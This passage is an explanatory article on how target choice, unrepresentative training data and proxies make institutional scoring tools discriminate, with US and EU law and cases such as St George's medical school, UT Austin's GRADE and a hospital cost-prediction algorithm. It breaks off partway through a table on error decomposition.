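# How unrepresentative data and poor model design make institutions' AI tools discriminate

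## How institutions build scoring tools, and how unequal results are measured

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that scores, ranks or sorts people treats some groups worse than others. Universities use such software to help decide whom to admit and which students to support. Welfare offices use it to choose which claims to investigate, public employment services to choose which jobseekers to help, and employers to draw up shortlists. An institution can treat women, disabled people or an ethnic minority worse without anyone there intending to. The cause may be what the software predicts, whose records it was trained on, which facts about a person it uses, or where the institution sets the cutoff between yes and no.

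Many of these tools use machine learning. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2018 study for the Council of Europe, that older "expert systems" worked from knowledge that specialists supplied by hand, which was slow and expensive. A machine learning program searches past records for correlations between facts about people and some outcome, so nobody writes the rules. The institution then uses those correlations to predict the outcome for new people.

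### From past records to a decision

Suppose a university gets more applications than it can accept. Its admissions office wants to pick the applicants who will do well, and it has the files of everyone it admitted over the past ten years.

Somebody has to define "doing well" before a computer can predict it. *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes this step as translating a problem into a question about the value of a "target variable", and adds that the right choice is often not obvious. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people roughly agree on which e-mails are spam, but not on what makes a good employee. A good student is no easier to define. The university chooses graduation within six years as its target, the outcome that the model will predict, and gives each former student a label that records whether they graduated in that time.

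The staff then select the inputs, the recorded facts the model may use. They choose school grades, an admission test score, the postcode and the number of advanced courses. The inputs and labels of all the former students make up the training data.

The model is a formula that turns a person's inputs into a score between 0 and 1, which the university reads as the chance of graduating. In the simplest models, each input has a weight, a number that sets how far the input raises or lowers the score, and training means finding good weights. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores every former student and compares each score with the student's label, which is 1 for a graduate and 0 for a dropout. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the score and the label. For a score of 0.9, the error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the student graduated and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81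 if the student dropped out. The computer shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error across all the records, and repeats this until the average stops falling.

The calculation doesn't account for causes, so if students from one postcode graduated more often, that postcode will raise a score, whether the reason was good teaching or rich parents. The computer minimises the average error, so a large group affects the weights more than a small one. Suppose four in five former students belong to group A and the rest to group B. A change of weights that cuts the error for A by 0.01 and raises it for B by 0.03 still lowers the average by 0.002 (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.03), so the computer keeps it.

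Developers usually hold back some of the old files from training and test the finished model on them. If the results look good enough, the university runs the model on new applicants, whose outcomes aren't yet known, and sets a cut-off score, such as 0.5. It may make offers to applicants based on the cut-off alone, or admissions officers may read some of the files before deciding.

### Where bias enters

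The main analysis of how this process goes wrong is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article that Zuiderveen Borgesius calls seminal. It examines how data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records, can discriminate even when nobody intends it to. Barocas and Selbst also presented the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. They argue that discrimination can arise from how an organisation defines the target, labels past cases, collects those cases and chooses inputs, and from proxies, meaning here inputs that carry information about group membership. An organisation that wants to exclude a group can also hide that intent behind any of these choices.

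Most of that list concerns the making of the model. What an institution does with the scores afterwards can add more bias. At the imagined university, the openings are these:

1. The target may be a poor one. Graduation depends on money and health as well as ability, so a model that predicts it can mark down able students who are likely to run short of money. (People also use "proxy" for a target like this, which stands in for what the institution really wants to know.)
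2. The training data may contain too few people from group B for the computer to find the patterns that matter for them.
3. The training data come out of the university's own past choices. It has graduation results only for people it admitted, a problem that researchers call selective labels, and if earlier officers were harder on group B, that affects which students are in the files at all.
4. An input may give away group membership, as a postcode can, or may measure one group less well than another.
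5. The cut-off, any later adjustment of the scores, and the officers who review them can all move places from one group to the other.
6. The university may have a large language model read the application essays. Such a model has learned from very large amounts of text, and brings along patterns from documents that nobody in the admissions office chose.

### One tool, two groups

This year 1,000 people apply, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Suppose the university knew which applicants would graduate if admitted, though no real university can know this. The tool selects every applicant it predicts will graduate, and the university admits all of them and no one else.

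| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Would graduate | 480 | 100 | 580 |
| of these, selected | 432 | 75 | 507 |
| of these, rejected | 48 | 25 | 73 |
| Would not graduate | 320 | 100 | 420 |
| of these, selected | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| of these, rejected | 240 | 85 | 325 |
| Base rate (share who would graduate) | 480/800 = 60% | 100/200 = 50% | 58% |
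| Accuracy (share of predictions that are right) | 672/800 = 84% | 160/200 = 80% | 832/1,000 = 83.2% |
| Selection rate (share selected) | 512/800 = 64% | 90/200 = 45% | 60.2% |
| Impact ratio (selection rate ÷ highest group's rate) | 1.00 | 45/64 = 0.70 | |
| False negative rate (share rejected, among those who would graduate) | 48/480 = 10% | 25/100 = 25% | 12.6% |
| False positive rate (share selected, among those who would not) | 80/320 = 25% | 15/100 = 15% | 22.6% |
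| Positive predictive value (share who would graduate, among those selected) | 432/512 = 84% | 75/90 = 83% | 84% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 83.2% accurate, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that figure about the tool's accuracy for group B, which supplies only a fifth of the applicants. If accuracy in group B fell from 80% to 60%, the overall figure would still be 79.2%.

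Reporting results separately by group, which researchers call disaggregation, helps only a little if accuracy is the only measure reported. Accuracy counts every mistake alike, so the small difference between 84% and 80% doesn't show that the tool's mistakes tend to favor group A and count against group B. In group A, the tool gets 128 people wrong, and 80 of them (five in eight) receive a place although they would not graduate. In group B, it gets 40 people wrong, and 25 of them (also five in eight) are rejected although they would have graduated.

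The two error rates show this. Applicants who would graduate have a 25% chance of rejection in group B and a 10% chance in group A. Applicants who would not graduate also fare better in group A, where a quarter of them are admitted. Which error harms people depends on the outcome the model predicts. At the university, a positive prediction helps the applicant, so a false negative harms someone who would have graduated. In a welfare office whose model predicts fraud, a false positive can lead to an investigation of an honest claimant.

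A defender of the tool could also point to its positive predictive value, which is nearly the same in both groups. Admitted students therefore graduate at about the same rate whichever group they come from, and a dean who looked only at students on campus would see nothing wrong. Any unfairness falls on applicants the university rejects. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise the positive predictive value and both error rates, so institutions have to choose between these measures.

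The tool is also biased in the statistical sense, meaning that its errors tend to go in one direction. It predicts 32 too many graduates in group A (512 instead of 480) and 10 too few in group B (90 instead of 100).

US employment regulators have long used a cruder measure, the impact ratio, which leaves out graduation. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 for any race, sex or ethnic group as "evidence of adverse impact", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Smaller differences may also count if they are significant, so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether an employer broke the law. Computer scientists have often used the threshold as if it did. Raghavan and Kim, in an article on the rule's limitations, observe that many efforts to make models fair refer to it as a measure of legal compliance. In their example,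 a benefit goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.74, which is slightly better than the university's 0.70.

The ratio of 0.70 reflects differences in both base rates and error rates. A perfect tool would select every future graduate and nobody else, so it would take 60% of group A and 50% of group B, for a ratio of 0.83, which passes. A tool with group A's error rates in both groups would select 115 people from group B (90 of the 100 who would graduate and 25 of the rest), or 57.5%, for a ratio of 0.90. So of the 19 percentage points between the actual selection rates, 6.5 come from the difference in base rates and 12.5 from the tool's different error rates in group B. The ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a lottery that admitted 60% of each group would have a ratio of 1.0 without predicting who would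 graduate.

The base rates may partly reflect how the university treats each group. If it gives group B students worse advice or less financial help, it is partly responsible for their lower graduation rate.

### When an unequal result is unlawful

A statistically biased tool can still be legal. If a model underrates students who commute, discrimination law will probably not help them, because most statutes protect only listed characteristics such as skin colour. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI can sort people into new classes that match no protected group, and that the law may not cover this sorting even when it is unfair.

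A screen can also be illegal even if it measures something without error. The leading American case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), whose history the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The power company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. It is easy to record correctly whether someone finished high school, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because the requirements fell harder on Black applicants and employees and neither was significantly related to job performance.

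US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means the disproportionate harm that a neutral rule does to one group without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, prohibits both, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Under amendments passed in 1991, a disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes the unequal result. The employer may then answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. If the table came from an employer,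 the ratio of 0.70 would help the worker with the first step but would not settle the other two.

University admissions in the United States fall under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal funding. Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its own Title VI regulations. The four-fifths threshold, when applied to admissions, is therefore a benchmark borrowed from employment.

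European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when an institution treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It requires no proof of a hostile motive, which makes it somewhat wider than disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive also covers education, so if groups A and B were ethnic groups, a European university would have to justify using the tool. It would have no fixed ratio for judging in advance whether the difference in results was large enough to be a legal concern.

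The two American prohibitions can conflict. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the university would have to select 103 people from group B instead of 90. It could do that by lowering the cut-off for group B alone, but then it would be treating applicants differently because of their group. In *Ricci*, which arose from a similar conflict, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

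Barocas and Selbst trace the conflict to two theories of what discrimination law is for. The anticlassification view is that the law should stop institutions from sorting people by group, and the antisubordination view is that it should stop practices that keep some groups below others. The Office of Legal Counsel took the anticlassification view in June 2026, when it concluded that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The guidelines let an employer keep a screen with unequal results once a validation study shows that the screen is related to the job. The office considers that requirement too demanding. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Almost any model with some predictive power would pass that test.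 Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues for the older test in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows thinks a machine that scores résumés should be judged as any other screen is, by whether it measures what the job requires. In 2023 the EEOC had applied its adverse-impact analysis to AI in *Title VII and AI*, a guidance document for employers.

A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). But the June 2026 opinion lacks the force of law, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), advised employers that they can still face liability. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the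 Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, though this would not bind the other agencies that use them. According to *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, a report on the small British site TrustList, the EEOC voted two to one on 8 December 2026. Disparate-impact liability under Title VII survives such a vote because Congress wrote it into the statute and an agency cannot repeal it.

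## Training a model on the wrong target

The imagined university chose graduation as its target, so it has to wait up to six years for each label. It could instead have trained a model to predict the admissions committee's decisions, which are already recorded on every old application. That model would imitate the committee, including any prejudice among its members. Predicting graduation avoids this, but graduation is only a stand-in for what the university wants to know, and it may be a worse stand-in for one group than for another. Training can't correct either fault, because a model can match bad labels very closely.

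### A program that copied the selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and made offers to about 70% of those, so it rejected most applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and a selector, had begun writing a computer program in the 1970s to screen these applications, both to save time and to make selection more consistent.

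Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how Franglen analysed his colleagues' choices, wrote them into the program, and kept modifying it until its results matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the selectors both graded the year's applicants. They agreed 90 to 95% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, though Lowry and Macpherson call the figure a correlation, which is a slightly different measure. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Zuiderveen Borgesius treats the school's old admission files as the program's training data. Franglen adjusted the rules by hand until the output fitted the selectors' choices, just as a learning algorithm automatically adjusts its rules to fit the labels in its training data.

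The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name alone could bring a 15-point penalty, and that women received an average penalty of three points. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986 when he happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and as a non-white woman, which gave 37. Lower scores were better in Collier's account, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point gap equals the two penalties combined.

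Some people at the school already knew. Collier writes that Evans had raised concerns in 1984 and his manager told him to keep them confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, internal reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Even so, the school later said it had no idea the program took account of race, as Younge (1995) reports in *Figure it out*.

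Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. They had published evidence that same year of discrimination in how London medical schools selected students, according to *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych* by City St George's, the successor to St George's. The Commission reported in February 1988 that St George's had discriminated by race and sex. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview for those reasons alone. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures, according to a government answer to Parliament in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). It scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down. The Commission could have issued a formal non-discrimination notice against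 the school but decided not to.

The bias was not visible in the makeup of the school's student body. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students, compared with 11% of its Caucasian students, had entered through clearing, when British universities fill leftover places after exam results come out. Many non-Caucasian students had therefore got in late, on their exam grades. To find the bias, the school would have had to compare selection rates at the interview stage, but nobody collected the necessary data on applicants' ethnicity. The Commission recommended adding a question about ethnicity to the application form.

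### Why agreement with past decisions proves little

The school's administrators concluded from the 90–95% agreement that the program could replace human selectors. But the agreement measured only how closely the program matched the selectors, not whether either was fair.

Suppose a school has 2,000 applicants and 500 interviews in a year. Its selectors turn away 60 people because of their race or sex and give those interviews to 60 other applicants. A program that perfectly copies the selectors agrees with them about all 2,000 applicants. A program that applies the same academic standards but ignores race and sex disagrees with them about 120 applicants, the 60 whom the selectors wrongly turned away and the 60 who took their interviews. Its agreement is only 94%, so the discriminatory program looks better by this measure. To raise the fair program's agreement above 94%, the school would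 have to make it copy some of the selectors' discrimination.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new prejudice and only reproduced what was "already in the system". They are right about where the bias came from, but human selectors differ, and an applicant might get an unprejudiced one, whereas the program applied the same penalties to everybody. The program did help its victims in one way, because the Commission could read its rules and use them as concrete evidence of a kind that is hard to get from a panel of doctors.

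Admissions decisions at other medical schools would not have been much better as labels. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the United Kingdom's 28 medical schools in 1990, two years after the Commission's report. Ethnic minority applicants had somewhat weaker qualifications and tended to apply later. Even after allowing for such differences, the study found them 1.46 times less likely to win a place. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. Surnames would have helped a model trained on those decisions to predict them, for the same reason that they helped Franglen's program.

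### GRADE

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin chose the same target thirty years later. Its admissions committee had a fixed number of professors but received almost three times as many PhD applications as in the early 1990s. Waters and Miikkulainen describe the model they built to help, the GRaduate ADmissions Evaluator, in *GRADE* (2013). They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled as admitted or rejected, to predict how likely the committee was to admit a new applicant.

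GRADE's inputs included grades, scores on the GRE (a standard American test for graduate applicants), previous universities, research area, preferred adviser and the words in letters of recommendation. Waters and Miikkulainen also tried applicants' statements of purpose, but left them out because they did not improve the predictions. GRADE had no information about publications or awards.

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted inputs into a total *s* and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). During training, the computer minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. An input therefore keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The designers encoded each file as 427 numbers, and all but 58 ended up with a weight of zero.

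One of GRADE's most heavily weighted inputs was the department's record of admitting people from each applicant's last university, which the designers used as a measure of that university's quality. The input was an estimated admission rate, and for a university with few past applicants it stayed close to the average for rarely seen universities. As an invented example, suppose that average counts as ten imaginary applicants, one of them successful. If the department rejected all ten real applicants from a university, the estimate would be (1 + 0)/(10 + 10), or 5%. If it admitted five of the ten, the estimate would be (1 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 30%. (GRADE used a logarithmic version of the estimate.) If earlier committees had undervalued a university, its next graduates started with a low estimate however good they were. Another input classed universities as "elite", "good" or "other", based on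 a survey of the department's professors.

GRADE converted each probability into a score between 0 and 5, like the ones that reviewers gave. A middling applicant got about 3.5. In 2013, the first year of full use, the score sorted 588 applicants into three piles:

| GRADE score | Applicants | What reviewers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 (likely to be admitted) | 27 | Quick check of the score |
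| 3.83 to 4.4 (possible) | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below (likely to be rejected) | 413 | Quick check of the score |

A check took about a fifth as long as a full review. Reviewers looked for information the model lacked, such as publications, and did a full review only if they disagreed with the score. Before GRADE, every file had at least two full reviews. The average fell from 2.06 full reviews per applicant in 2011 to 0.62 in 2013, and 362 of the 588 files got only a check. Waters and Miikkulainen put the drop in full reviews at 71% and estimate that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews instead of 549.

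The score was supposed to estimate an applicant's quality, but the model was trained on the committee's decisions, which also depended on how many new students the professors wanted in each research area. The department received so many good applicants in machine learning and robotics that their chances of admission were lower, so the model gave them lower scores.

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly in 2013. As Waters and Miikkulainen point out, this is not very meaningful, because the committee rejected 84.4% of applicants and a program that rejected everyone would have been right that often. GRADE got only about 16 more decisions right than such a program would have. It was more useful for ranking applicants, and could pick out roughly half of the rejected ones with almost no errors. But an "error" here means a disagreement with the committee's decision, and in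 2013 the committee had seen the scores before deciding, so some of the agreement may come from reviewers who followed GRADE.

Waters and Miikkulainen also tested for bias. They gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, and all three received zero weight. They concluded that the department's admissions decisions "are based on academic merit".

This conclusion is too strong. A clearly non-zero weight would have been evidence of bias, but a biased committee could still produce a weight of zero. The penalty removes any input that reduces the average error only slightly, and a bias against a small group has little effect on that average. The test also can't detect bias that other inputs already account for. Suppose the committee had admitted 20% of applicants from most colleges and 10% of equally good applicants from women's colleges. The input for the college would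 then explain the whole difference. Adding the applicant's sex wouldn't reduce the error, so sex would get a weight of zero even though the committee had been unfair to women.

GRADE's critics made much the same objection in 2020, after its creators gave a talk at the University of Maryland. They argued in Inside Higher Ed's *The Death and Life of an Admissions Algorithm* (2020) that the model could undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that letters of recommendation carry gender bias. GRADE rewarded letters with words such as "best" and "research" and marked down those with "good" and "class". Manish Raghavan, then a doctoral candidate at Cornell who studied bias in algorithms, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups. Yasmeen Musthafa, a physics PhD student who had warned about GRADE on Twitter, objected that letters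 and personal statements exist to give people with weaker grades a chance. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, said the model had built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He added that decisions about people, unlike identifying a dog in a picture, have no obvious correct answer to check a program against.

GRADE's creators replied that it was only meant to reproduce what the committee had been doing, not to make better decisions than people could. That is accurate, but it means that a fair result depended on the committee having been fair, and they offered only the zero-weight test as evidence of that.

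In a statement to Texas Standard, a public radio programme, the university said that the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because changes in the data and software had made it increasingly hard to maintain. The university also said that GRADE never decided who got in, since at least one professor evaluated applicants at each stage. *UT Austin GRADE Algorithm Allegedly Reinforced Historical Inequalities*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, instead attributes the suspension to faculty concerns about inequality. The maintenance explanation has better support, because the criticism that Inside Higher Ed describes came after the department had stopped, and its article gives no other official reason. The university's statement mentions efforts to "reduce bias in admissions decisions" but does not connect them to the end of GRADE. Private doubts may still have played a part.

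### Predicting a stand-in

An institution can avoid training a model on past committees' decisions by having it predict a later outcome instead. But what the institution wants to know, such as who will make a good doctor or who most needs help, is seldom in a database, so it has to choose a substitute that is recorded.

Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and bad public transport will make them late more often. The model will then score them lower, even if they do the job better than their colleagues and the company has recorded every arrival correctly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives examples where the records themselves are uneven. Arrests stand in for crime although the police watch poor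 neighbourhoods more closely, and diagnoses stand in for illness although some people get worse medical care. No measurement is perfect, but errors threaten equal treatment when they lower one group's labels more than another's.

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

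The researchers obtained data that outsiders rarely get: the tool's inputs, target and scores, and the patients' later outcomes. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

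The tool treated the two groups almost equally when judged by cost, the target it was trained to predict. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

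Both results can hold because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors perceive Black patients differently. Whatever the mix of causes, a model that predicts costs correctly will rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one, so making its predictions more accurate would not fix the problem.

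### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital enrolled patients this way, and the simulation used each patient's actual number of illnesses, which a model would have to predict.

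A second experiment shows more directly what a change of target can do. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, with a different target for each, and compared the top 3% of scores on patients held back from training:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
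| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so switching would help a hospital find its sickest patients but make it worse at finding its most expensive ones.

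Actual enrolment was lower than would be expected from either automatic selection or the models, because doctors and eligibility rules also affected who enrolled. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, and 19.2% of those patients were Black. If the hospital had filled the same number of places with the patients whose predicted health was worst, 29.2% would have been Black. If it had chosen those with the highest predicted costs, 17.2% would have been Black.

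The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering almost 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This test used stored records. The paper reports plans to build the improvement into later versions but gives no evidence on how patients fared under a corrected tool.

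*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same kind of health programme and examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model finds. Inputs matter more than usual when the target is a stand-in, as spending is for need. How close a patient lives to a hospital, for example, may help to predict spending because people nearby go more often. If distance has nothing to do with how ill patients are, adding it improves the model's predictions of spending but makes it worse at finding the patients who need care.

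An institution may also want to check its target for bias before building a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the health-cost data. The researchers took a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, balanced it by race and labelled it with each of the three targets in turn. They report that even this sample was enough to identify the least biased target. However, the method can only compare targets that have been recorded, so a hospital with only cost data would have no alternative to test.

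*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) examines another common stand-in, the recorded diagnosis. Someone can have diabetes for years before a doctor records it. The researchers trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the results of a blood test, then used each to select 10% of participants for testing. Among non-white participants with diabetes-range results but no diagnosis, the model trained on diagnoses identified 32%, and the one trained on blood tests identified 89%. The figure for white participants was the same with both models.

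Most of that improvement came from testing many more people. The model trained on blood tests selected 74% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26% for the other model. With either model, only about 3% of those selected had diabetes-range results. The better target therefore directed more tests to a group with more undetected disease (2.6% of non-white participants, compared with 0.7% of white ones), but the model was hardly better at identifying who in that group had it. Selecting so many people is worthwhile when selection means a blood test, but a welfare office that chose people for fraud investigations in the same way would put three-quarters of a group under suspicion and find very few cases of fraud.

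### Choosing a target for admissions

A university that wants to score applicants faces the same choice between what it has on file and what it wants to know. Three obvious targets differ in who has a label, how long the label takes, and what can lower it for reasons other than ability:

| | Committee approval | First-year grades | Graduation within six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a label | Every past applicant | Admitted students who took first-year courses | Admitted students |
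| Time until the label is available | Months | About a year after entry | Up to six years after entry |
| What can lower it unfairly | Prejudice, unfamiliar schools, a shortage of places in one subject | Weaker schooling, paid work, uneven marking, harder courses | Lack of money, illness, caring duties, poor support |

Committee approval is the only one of the three targets that exists for rejected applicants, so it appeals to anyone who needs a lot of data. But more labels don't help if the committee was unfair. *Exploring Ethnic Inequalities in Admission to Russell Group Universities* found that a group of leading British universities made fewer offers to ethnic minority applicants than to comparably qualified white ones, after allowing for how competitive their courses were. The data lacked applicants' predicted grades, their results in the exams at 16 and the exact subjects each course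 required, and these may explain some of the gap. A model trained on those offers would reproduce the gap whatever its cause.

First-year grades record what students did once they arrived, but it matters which assessment a model is trained to predict. *The Academic Backbone* followed 715 students at a London medical school. Non-white students had school grades at least as good as those of white students, yet did worse in both their basic science exams and their clinical assessments at medical school. In a later postgraduate exam for physicians, the two groups did equally well, though not every doctor takes that exam, so the comparison may involve a somewhat different set of people. A model trained on medical school marks could therefore rate non-white applicants lower than a model trained on the later exam would. Men did better in basic science and women in clinical work, so a school could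 also make its model favour either sex by choosing which marks to predict.

Graduation is closer to what most universities want for their students, and a single harsh marker or a bad first term affects it less. But it takes years to observe, so a model trained today would learn from people who entered at least six years ago, when courses, fees and support may have been different.

The university can measure how much the choice of target matters by adapting the experiment with the three health models. It would train one model to predict first-year grades and another to predict graduation, using the same students and inputs, and compare how many applicants from group B rank near the top of each list. If group B gets 12% of the top places under one target and 18% under the other, the difference comes from the target. A model that predicts committee approval can't be compared with these two on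 equal terms, because its training data must also include rejected applicants.

The university can't tell from the comparison which target is right, because that depends on what it does with the score. Suppose a model correctly predicts that an able student is likely to drop out for lack of money. If the admissions office used the prediction to reject the student, it would be punishing the student for being poor. If the financial aid office used the same prediction to decide who gets a grant, the money could keep the student at university.

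## Groups with too few examples in the training data

Suppose the university has chosen graduation as the outcome to predict. The model can still work badly for group B if few past students came from that group. Training may produce a rule that suits the larger group, and the model's estimates for group B may be little better than guesses. More records from group B would make those estimates more reliable, but the rule may still fit the group poorly.

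### A rule that suits the majority

A simple model might predict that applicants will graduate if their school mark, out of 100, reaches a cut-off. In this example, the training data contain 900 students from group A and 100 from group B. The best cut-off is 60 for A but 50 for B, because many students in B went to schools that mark more harshly, where a 50 reflects about as much learning as a 60 elsewhere. Even the best cut-off misclassifies some students, and each 5 points away from it misclassifies another 4% of the group.

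| Common cut-off | Extra errors in A | Extra errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 55 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

Training sets the cutoff at 60 because that gives the fewest errors overall. All eight extra errors affect group B students with marks in the fifties, who the model predicts will drop out although most of them would graduate.

Collecting more records in the same proportions doesn't change which cut-off training picks. With 9,000 students from A and 1,000 from B, the three cut-offs produce 80, 400 and 720 extra errors, and training still picks the cut-off of 60. With 500 students from each group, all three produce 40 extra errors, so favouring A no longer reduces the total, but any cut-off applied to both groups still misjudges some students. Reweighting, which makes B's records count for more, also moves errors from one group to the other. A model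 that also takes account of how harshly each applicant's school marks does help, but the university has to collect that information if it has no record of it.

### Estimates that depend on luck

Small samples lead to errors even when one rule would suit everyone. Suppose that 20% of students in each group drop out, and the model has to estimate this rate from 900 records for group A and 100 for group B. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a true rate *p* and *n* records. That gives 1.3 percentage points for A and 4 for B. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the estimate will usually lie between 17% and 23% for A and between 12% and 28% for B.

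These errors can go in either direction, so another sample of 100 students might make group B look better than it is. But the university trains the model on the one sample it has and applies the result to every applicant. If that sample makes group B look worse than it is, the whole group is at a disadvantage until someone retrains the model. The standard error is even larger for smaller subgroups, and would be almost 13 points for ten mature students in group B. To estimate B's rate as precisely as A's, the university would need 900 records from B, nine times as many as it has.

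### Which errors more data can cure

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a general version of this distinction. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For any one person, these models' predictions have a majority verdict. There is also a best possible prediction, the one that would be right most often for people with the same inputs from the same group. A group's average error then has three parts:

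| Part of the error | Where it comes from | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People with identical inputs have different outcomes, so even the best possible prediction is sometimes wrong | Better or additional inputs |
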